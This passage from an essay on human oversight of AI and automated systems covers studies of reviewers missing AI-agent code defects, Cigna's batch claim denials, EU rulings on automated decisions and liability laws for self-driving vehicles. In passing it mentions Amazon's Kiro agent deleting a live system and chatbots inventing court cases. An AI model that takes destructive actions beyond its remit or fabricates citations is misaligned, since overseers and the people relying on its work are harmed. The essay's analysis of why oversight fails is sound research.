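*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an overseer's job. In the study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills each had an AI agent write six short pieces of code. Two pieces were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two had a defect that the check didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

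Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven members each.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required automatic check, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

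People who judge an overseer after an accident already know about the agent's mistake, which is much easier to see once someone has pointed it out. A log showing that she opened the file, ran tests and approved the result within six minutes could look like either diligence or negligence, depending on what the reader already knew.

Visible failures seemed to make participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The counts also seem to be off by one, because the paper elsewhere reports a 40% success rate after a visible failure, or 14 of 35, but these counts total 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate would double.

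Experts don't necessarily do much better. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Education experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted in its ratings, and objected to 10% of its correct outputs. They often recognised a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, only slightly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

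Errors in human work are hard to find too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews experiments on scientific peer review, including one in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68% of them missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. So some of the difficulty comes from checking any finished work that looks competent.

Laboratory tasks differ from real jobs, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Programmers at work know their own code, can ask colleagues and may care more about the outcome. But two-thirds of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set contained a defect, which should have made participants more suspicious than someone whose agent is usually right.

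### Five errors in a thousand

A low error rate creates a further problem even for an overseer who is always attentive. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 5 are wrong. The overseer catches 60% of the errors, more than the reviewers above did, and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct decisions.

She correctly rejects 3 decisions. She also rejects 5% of 995, or about 50, that were fine. So about 50 of her 53 rejections are mistaken, and 2 errors get through anyway. The same overseer looks much better if the system is worse:

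| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she rejects | Good decisions she rejects | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | about 50 | 94% |
| 50 | 30 | about 48 | 61% |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 25% |

With the catch rate and false alarm rate from *EduPanel*, the overseer in the first row would do even worse, rejecting about 2 errors and 100 good decisions.

Somebody notices each rejection, because a customer waits, a colleague has to redo the work, or a manager asks for a reason. About 17 times out of 18, the overseer then learns that the system was right. The two errors she approved may not surface for months, and may never be traced to her. If she learned only from this feedback, she would reasonably conclude that her doubts are usually wrong and stop acting on them.

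If the reviewer approves everything, she makes 5 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, compared with 52 if she keeps rejecting those that look wrong to her. A company that measures reviewers by their agreement with the final outcome would therefore rate her higher for approving everything. When one of the five errors harms someone, the records will show that she approved it.

Preventing 3 errors is still worth 50 mistaken rejections if an error does more than about 17 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. That is very likely for a wrong cancer diagnosis and unlikely for a misfiled invoice. But the overseer bears most of the annoyance and doesn't benefit from the harm she prevents.

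The overseer's rejections are more useful if they only send cases to someone for a full check. Her 53 rejected cases contain 3 errors, a rate of 5.7%, compared with 0.5% in the original pile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts a full check at 27 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of cases are wrong. Fully checking all 1,000 decisions would take 450 hours and save 50. Checking only the 53 would take about 24 hours and save 30, if the full check finds every error. The overseer would then save time overall only if her first look took less than about 22 seconds per decision.

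This arrangement depends on overseers being willing to pass on cases they are unsure of. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and the researchers pay participants for accuracy.

### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that overseers can catch errors comes from a real workplace, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score risk from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of being placed outside the home was 18 or more, an investigation was the default, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one.

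The county later discovered that a glitch had corrupted some of the scores, because database queries had returned zeros for facts that the records contained. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The tool had also changed their decisions overall, so they weren't just ignoring it.

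Several features of the job probably helped. The workers had heard the caller's account, which was not an input to the tool, and could look at the government records themselves. This gave them independent information for judging the score, unlike a reviewer who sees only a recommendation. Some had presumably screened calls before the tool existed, so their skills hadn't had time to fade. If Bainbridge was right, workers who had always worked with the tool might do worse.

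The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where someone could in principle know the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears more in predictions about people, where any forecast will sometimes be wrong. Call screeners make predictions of this kind, so they may start out more sceptical of an algorithm than a radiologist would be.

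In the study, a score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have shown. Most of the wrong scores were close to the intended ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors. The intended score may itself have been a poor guide to a child's safety, so overriding a wrong score wasn't necessarily the right decision about a family.

Overseers may also catch some kinds of error more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations but discount mistakenly harsh ones. Overseers who correct errors in only one direction can't make a system accurate, because the errors in the other direction remain.

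### Whether a human improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of more than 100 experiments to test whether adding a human usually helps, which a study of a single AI system can't show. On average, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination outperformed both when humans were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

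The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about generative AI, almost all of them new. Humans with AI beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, humans with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors by the agents.

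These averages suggest that if a hospital's software diagnoses more accurately than its doctors, a rule that lets a doctor overrule it could harm patients, because some overrides will replace right answers with wrong ones. If the doctors are better, the same rule should help. Legislators who require a human everywhere implicitly assume that the human is usually more accurate, which may become less true as AI improves.

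But oversight has purposes other than improving average performance. A human who makes routine decisions slightly worse might still be worth having if she stops one catastrophic decision in ten thousand, and most of these experiments couldn't detect an effect that rare. People may also want a human to hear their case for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Neither argument justifies assuming, without testing, that she will catch errors.

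Ben Green reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because having a human involved makes the tools seem safe. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using a tool. Green goes too far if he means that human oversight never works, given the Allegheny study, but his demand for evidence would have been reasonable there too, and the county could have met it.

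### Ways to make overseers better

A clearer display doesn't necessarily make overseers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants often missed small errors in the agent's long record of actions. In one task, which asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, participants found errors faster with this interface but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Some accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

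Another approach uses prompts and delays, called cognitive forcing functions, to make people think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that these reduced over-reliance on AI compared with explaining its advice, but participants liked the most effective designs least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested them on an AI's plans for writing projects, with prompts about the plan's assumptions or what might go wrong. It measured both how accurate people's feedback was and how often they changed their minds, which is sensible because a prompt that only makes people more doubtful would add to the 50 mistaken rejections.

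*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another experiment, in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors before training. Short courses improved this only modestly.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving overseers fewer decisions and more time helps them catch errors. When Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle, they solved far fewer puzzles but followed faulty advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72% and 75%). Time pressure made it harder to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. So extra time might help overseers correct errors more than it helps them notice errors.

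*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, hypothesises that people review requests less closely as they receive more in a session, but doesn't test this. It also suggests requiring approval only for risky actions and making mistakes reversible. An overseer would then face fewer decisions, and if risky actions go wrong more often than others, a larger share of her rejections would be right. But a company would have to classify the risks correctly, and Amazon's engineers presumably didn't expect Kiro to delete a live system.

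Feedback has the most encouraging results. Halfway through the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw which of their first three solutions worked. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, which is a useful suspicion for an overseer.

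Employers could produce the same effect by planting errors among the real decisions and telling overseers afterwards which ones they missed. In the example above, adding 45 planted errors to the 1,000 decisions would bring the number of errors to 50, of which the overseer would catch 30. About 3 in 8 of her rejections would then be right, instead of 1 in 18, even if her skill didn't improve. The employer would need to remove the planted errors before they did any harm, and the overseer would spend part of her time on them.

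Planting errors also measures how much effective control reviewers have, at least over the kinds of error the employer thinks to plant. If a company's experienced reviewers catch 40% of planted errors when they are trying hard, missing one real error is very weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. It would be much stronger evidence if her colleagues caught 95%. A company that has never measured this rate has little basis for saying which figure is closer to its own.

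## Workplace records of human sign-off

Employers rarely publish how many errors their reviewers catch. Outsiders learn about sign-off in ordinary jobs mostly from leaked documents, lawsuits and software that records each click. These sources can show how much time reviewers had, but usually not whether their decisions were right.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In many American states, a health insurer can't reject a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this requirement. Its system, which Cigna calls PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match, the software sent it to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signed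 denials in batches without opening the patient's file.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director signed 121,000 denials in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said Cigna wanted it because an ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for small tests was cheaper than questioning them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review, and it estimated that PxDx would reject 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per rejected claim, so a full review could have cost more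 than it saved.

The legal requirement had therefore protected patients in a way lawmakers may not have intended. Because a doctor's review was expensive, insurers did not challenge small claims. When batch signing made the review almost free, patients lost this protection even though the law had not changed. Cigna had not reviewed these claims carefully before either, but patients, rather than Cigna, now pay for its mistakes.

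Muney defended the system as a way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, including claims for unnecessary or harmful care. If the doctor only has to check whether two codes match, 1.2 seconds may be enough, but the software has already done that check, so her signature adds nothing. She is useful in this role only if she can notice something the list omits, and for that she needs the patient's file.

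More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records didn't show an earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor probably spent longer on the case than the first, but still applied a rule that made no sense for this patient.

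Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so its doctors would hear nothing more about the other 95%, including any they had wrongly denied. They did receive a monthly scorecard of how quickly they cleared cases. Cigna also set target times for work that required an actual decision. A report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before an expensive treatment. A former reviewer recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Even at four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

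Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Its spokesperson "categorically" rejected the account in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, cheap screenings. Cigna also said that the reviews happen after treatment and so don't stop anyone from getting care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company's lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another.

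Muney had told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, which is hard to reconcile with Cigna's version. The leaked figures don't fully settle which account is right. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each, but the reported average was six times as long, at 1.2 seconds. Some doctors may have looked at some claims, or the recorded time may include gaps between batches. The figures also don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, which matters most to patients.

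### Pushing the button in court

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The defendants are Cigna companies, although ProPublica had named three of the doctors who signed. So far, signing hasn't shifted liability from the company to those doctors. The signatures mainly let the company treat a software decision as a medical one.

Cigna argued that because its doctors used PxDx, a medical director had made each decision, as the patients' insurance plans promised. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plans' plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients could therefore pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans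 according to their terms. Two of them could also sue under a California law on unfair business practices, because another state law requires a licensed doctor to decide what is medically necessary.

At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the judge ruled that pushing a button isn't enough under these plans without deciding whether Cigna's doctors did more. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.

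Three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that their denials hadn't gone through the system, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he alleged that he learned only from the 2023 article that Cigna was using an algorithm on patients' claims. Patients evidently find it hard to tell whether a person or a program rejected their claim, even when the company has technically told them.

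By August 2026 two of the six patients remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the judge to extend the patients' deadline to apply for class-action status to 29 October 2026. He had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how long the doctors looked at each claim, and if the parties settle first, the public may never learn what the documents show about it.

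### Article 22 and Uber's reviewers

European law addresses the nominal reviewer more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, national or EU law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person is normally entitled to safeguards, such as the right to ask for human intervention.

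The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, since the article doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement. A company that wants to avoid the rule while spending as little as possible will add a reviewer who does very little. Courts then have to decide how much the reviewer must do.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's human reviews were meaningful, in one of three linked rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. It said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), the court found that Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team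 had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation.

A lower court had accepted Uber's account of its reviewers, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The appeal court treated the decisions as solely automated, which also gave the drivers a right to an explanation. Uber argued that explaining its fraud detection would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that the harm to the drivers outweighed that concern. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, notes that the court granted most of what the drivers had asked for.

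Access to information is a modest remedy for someone who has lost an income, and Uber was slow to provide even that. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber still hadn't complied. The court ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023)).

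The Cigna and Uber cases ended differently partly because different sides lacked evidence. Three Cigna patients lost their PxDx claims because they couldn't contradict the company's account of its own system, while Uber lost because it couldn't prove its account. Companies hold the logs, so a rule requiring them to prove that a review took place is much easier to enforce than one requiring outsiders to prove it didn't.

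A company could respond to the ruling by having its reviewers phone each driver and write down a reason, which might improve the reviews or only the paperwork. *Uber judgment*, a comment by the law firm BDK Advokati, argues that the person who intervenes must be authorised and competent to change the decision. Authority and competence are parts of effective control, but a reviewer with both could still have 300 cases to finish by the evening.

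A newer Dutch case raises the opposite problem. In the 2026 collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides with no human involved. No court has ruled in the foundation's favour, and it's hard to imagine a person usefully approving every fare. If the foundation wins, Uber might do better to let drivers contest patterns in their pay than to hire someone to sign off on each ride.

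### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to systems that only advise. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

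The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would deny having made the decision, the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and nobody would have to explain anything. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

This ruling is based on what happens in practice rather than on the presence of a person at the bank, and it places a duty on the company that built the score. That makes it more useful than the Uber ruling for preventing moral crumple zones, because the scoring company, unlike the bank clerk, can change the formula. The ruling does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement is some evidence of heavy reliance, but a bank that agrees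 with an accurate score 95% of the time may have checked every case.

### Loan staff who explain what they didn't decide

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers who regularly used AI or other automated systems in healthcare, finance and management. The five American finance workers used software that approved or rejected loans. They didn't sign off on its decisions, but they had to explain them. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one banker said.

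One loan officer described two friends with very similar finances, only one of whom got a loan, and he couldn't explain why. Two branch managers mentioned customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical event or a natural disaster, which the software gave them little opportunity to record. The researchers call these workers "explainers-of-record" and describe a mismatch between what the workers answer for and what they can decide.

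This accountability is only apparent, because customers can complain to the loan officer, but the loan officer can't change the software, and nothing in the interviews suggests that the complaints reached anyone who could. The harm to the worker is also milder than in Elish's cases. These workers had to give customers bad news that they couldn't fully explain, but the paper doesn't report that any employer punished them for the software's decisions.

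The six doctors in the study had more authority. Their software suggested diagnoses or marked something on a scan, and overruling it was a normal part of the job. The managers were in between. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. This matches the arithmetic in Section 7, where the reviewer's colleagues notice every rejection but hardly any wrong approvals. An employer could reduce the pressure by occasionally asking people to also justify agreeing with the system.

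Lee and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, so the study can't show how common any of this is. Each kind of AI system appeared mostly in one industry, so the differences might be due to medicine and banking rather than to the software. The researchers also didn't interview the customers or the executives who chose the systems. An executive might have said that branch staff never had much discretion over loans.

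*The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports similar findings from a larger study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, who spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They found that when employees couldn't keep learning from the people to whom they explained decisions, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. At the Allegheny child-welfare hotline, screeners who had heard the caller's account were also better at resisting wrong scores. The Kraków team might have caught more mistakes if it had talked to the drivers. In each case, the affected person has information that the system lacks, and contact with that person gives the reviewer grounds to disagree.

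### Approving AI-written code

In software companies, the work to review can grow faster than the number of reviewers. The Straits Times reported that in 2026 Amazon told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The report came during the dispute over outages described in Section 1, in which Amazon blamed "user error" and said only one incident had involved AI tools.

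If AI had little to do with the outages, it isn't obvious why AI-assisted changes in particular should need a senior signature. One innocent explanation is that AI tools let junior engineers make changes they don't fully understand, and a senior colleague can catch the resulting mistakes. Amazon doesn't appear to have published figures on whether outages fell after it introduced the rule.

Such a rule depends on the senior engineers' time. If a senior engineer reviews the work of five juniors, each of whom produces six changes a week, and a proper review takes 20 minutes, she spends 10 hours a week on reviews. If AI doubles the juniors' output, she needs 20 hours. If her employer still expects her to do the rest of her job, she will have about 10 minutes per change, but her signature in the log will look the same. The Straits Times also mentions an eight-month study of a US technology company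 where AI raised productivity but brought "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making", which are bad for someone whose job is to catch other people's mistakes.

A senior engineer in this position is more exposed to blame than the junior who wrote the code with AI. If an approved change brings down a website, the log will show her name and when she approved it, but someone would have to think to look up how many other changes were waiting. She would also find it harder than a loan officer to claim she had no authority, because she could have refused to approve the change.

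Coding agents also ask their users for approval, often many times an hour. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users accept 93% of its requests for permission. This figure doesn't show whether users are rubber-stamping the requests. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.5% of them. Users may have rejected the other 7% because they were careful, or because they changed their minds about what they wanted. An approval rate is informative only if someone also knows how many of the requests deserved approval, so planting errors among the requests and checking whether users catch them would be more useful than counting approvals.

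Many users stop approving individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and the interruptions are some evidence for it. But Anthropic benefits if people trust its agent, and its figures don't measure how many harmful steps the experienced users missed.

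### Lawyers and invented citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing is in a much better position to catch a machine's errors than Cigna's doctors or Amazon's engineers. In American federal courts, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases that sound real, but anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or so. The lawyer has the information, skill and authority to remove a fake one, and usually the time.

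The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which didn't exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for research, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The colleague failed as an overseer, and he deserved the blame because one search would have exposed the problem.

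Sanctions haven't stopped AI-invented material from appearing in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, and it grew from a handful in 2023 to several hundred by the end of 2025. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, concluded that fines and public embarrassment weren't working. She removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. She didn't sanction their firm because she thought it had taken reasonable precautions.

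The count could be growing even if sanctions deter lawyers, because lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and judges and opponents now look for invented cases. Many people in the database also represent themselves and have no licence to lose. Measuring deterrence would require knowing the share of lawyers' AI-assisted filings that contain invented cases, before and after courts in an area began imposing sanctions, but nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted.

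Small fines also might not work. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer half an hour, worth $200, and one brief in 50 contains an invented case. She then spends $10,000 worth of time for each invented case she finds. A $5,000 fine wouldn't make that worthwhile, even if courts caught every offender, but the prospect of losing a client or a licence might. A conscientious lawyer wouldn't make this calculation, because she has to read the cases anyway to know whether they support her argument.

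Going by the same figures, software would probably be a cheaper solution. It can check whether a citation exists for far less than $200, and a court could run it on every filing before a judge reads it. This would catch invented cases without relying on the threat of punishment. Lawyers would still need to read the cases they cite, because the software wouldn't catch a real case that the chatbot had misdescribed.

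## How different laws place liability when a machine acts

The courts, regulators and employers in the earlier sections mostly decided who should answer for a machine's error after it had happened. Legislators can decide this beforehand. It helps to compare their laws by who answers for the harm and what the overseer gets to help her do the job, which might include information, time, training, authority to stop the machine, or protection from liability. A law that makes her answer for the machine and gives her none of these creates a moral crumple zone by design.

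### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person is the "user-in-charge" of a car when an authorised self-driving feature is on and she is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it. During that time she doesn't commit an offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", so she can't be prosecuted if, for example, the car runs a red light.

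They have to look to the company instead. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and is named on a public register. A vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the liability rules also cover these companies' senior decision-makers.

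The user's immunity has several limits:

- It ends if the car asks her to take over, in what the Act calls a "transition demand", and the time allowed for this runs out. She keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car breaching its own safety requirements for a user who doesn't respond.
- It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a car that she leaves parked in an illegal place.
- She loses it if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation to do so.
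- For most other purposes she still counts as the driver, so she can be guilty of drink-driving while the car drives itself.

If the car creates a danger and she takes control too late to prevent a crash, she remains immune as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

This fits the test-track experiments in Section 7, where a request to take over was decisive. The Act requires the user to respond to such a request but not to notice the hazard herself. If the car never detects the problem, it never issues a request, and the company is responsible for what follows.

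The difficult cases will occur around the handover from the car to the user. If Britain makes the transition period, the time she has to take back control, as short as the one American regulators assumed for pilots, she will become liable again before she understands what is happening. She will then be the moral crumple zone again, only a few seconds later in the journey. The UK government hasn't settled these details, but the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, included a section on transition demands.

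The user must also prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period hadn't ended. The car's data should show both, but the company will probably hold that data and could face penalties if she proves her case. Parliament made one part easier for her, because if she produces some evidence that the car breached its requirements for an unresponsive user, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

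The Act wouldn't have helped either American driver in Section 4, because it authorises only cars that can drive safely and legally without supervision. New marketing rules address the confusion between these cars and cars that still need a human driver. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, the rules will limit companies' use of certain terms to describe the second kind from 7 January 2027. The jury in Florida heard evidence that Tesla had misled its customer about this difference.

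Victims can be compensated separately under an earlier Act, from 2018. The insurer pays when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Little of the 2024 Act is in operation yet. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*). In June the government published *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles it will use to decide which cars to authorise. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government authorises a car, so the immunity hasn't yet protected anyone.

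### Drones without a pilot in command

American aviation law makes the pilot in command personally responsible for an aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* reports that the FAA would stop certifying individual pilots in the traditional sense and instead make the operating company primarily responsible for having qualified people on every flight. DRONELIFE calls this a "corporate responsibility model".

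The proposal still assigns oversight to people. A flight coordinator would monitor drones, possibly several at once, and intervene when necessary. An operations supervisor would be responsible for compliance with the rules and for the safety of every mission, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). *Part 108*, a guide from the software vendor AirData, describes the supervisor as the final authority on the safe operation of all the operating company's drones. The old rule for pilots has similar wording, but the supervisor would be responsible for a whole fleet.

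Whether the supervisor becomes a crumple zone depends on what the company lets her do. If she can ground the fleet and refuse a contract, she has more control over safety than any single pilot had. If the sales department sets the flight schedule and she signs the forms, she resembles the compliance officer at MoneyGram.

Coordinators without a pilot's certificate would have none to lose after a crash, so the FAA would have fewer ways to punish them. But a certificate also shows other employers that a coordinator is qualified, which makes it easier for her to refuse an unsafe flight. She may find it harder if her only training came from her present employer.

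The FAA hasn't finished the rule. Its legal deadline was 7 December 2026, and shortly before then the final version was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July (AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said in July that the public version was "very much what's coming" (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). When the FAA reopened the consultation in January, it asked about how aircraft detect each other and which must give way (FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). It didn't ask again about personnel, so the new roles will probably stay in the final rule.

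### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since July 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can be far away and doesn't have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle meets a situation it can't resolve, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it stops safely and suggests a way around, which the supervisor can allow or refuse. The supervisor must also switch off the self-driving function when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and contact any passengers after the vehicle has put itself into a safe state.

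In return, the law requires the vehicle to alert the supervisor early enough and give her the data she needs to judge a manoeuvre. A separate regulation requires her to have a technical qualification. If she approves a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must reject it and stop, which protects the public from a mistaken override like the one at Three Mile Island.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must compensate victims even if nobody was careless. The supervisor can be liable if she was negligent, but the keeper has to insure her. She doesn't get the immunity that Britain offers, although her job is better defined than that of almost any other overseer described so far. Prosecutors could charge her over a death and easily use the log of her decisions as evidence. No well-known court case has tested her position.

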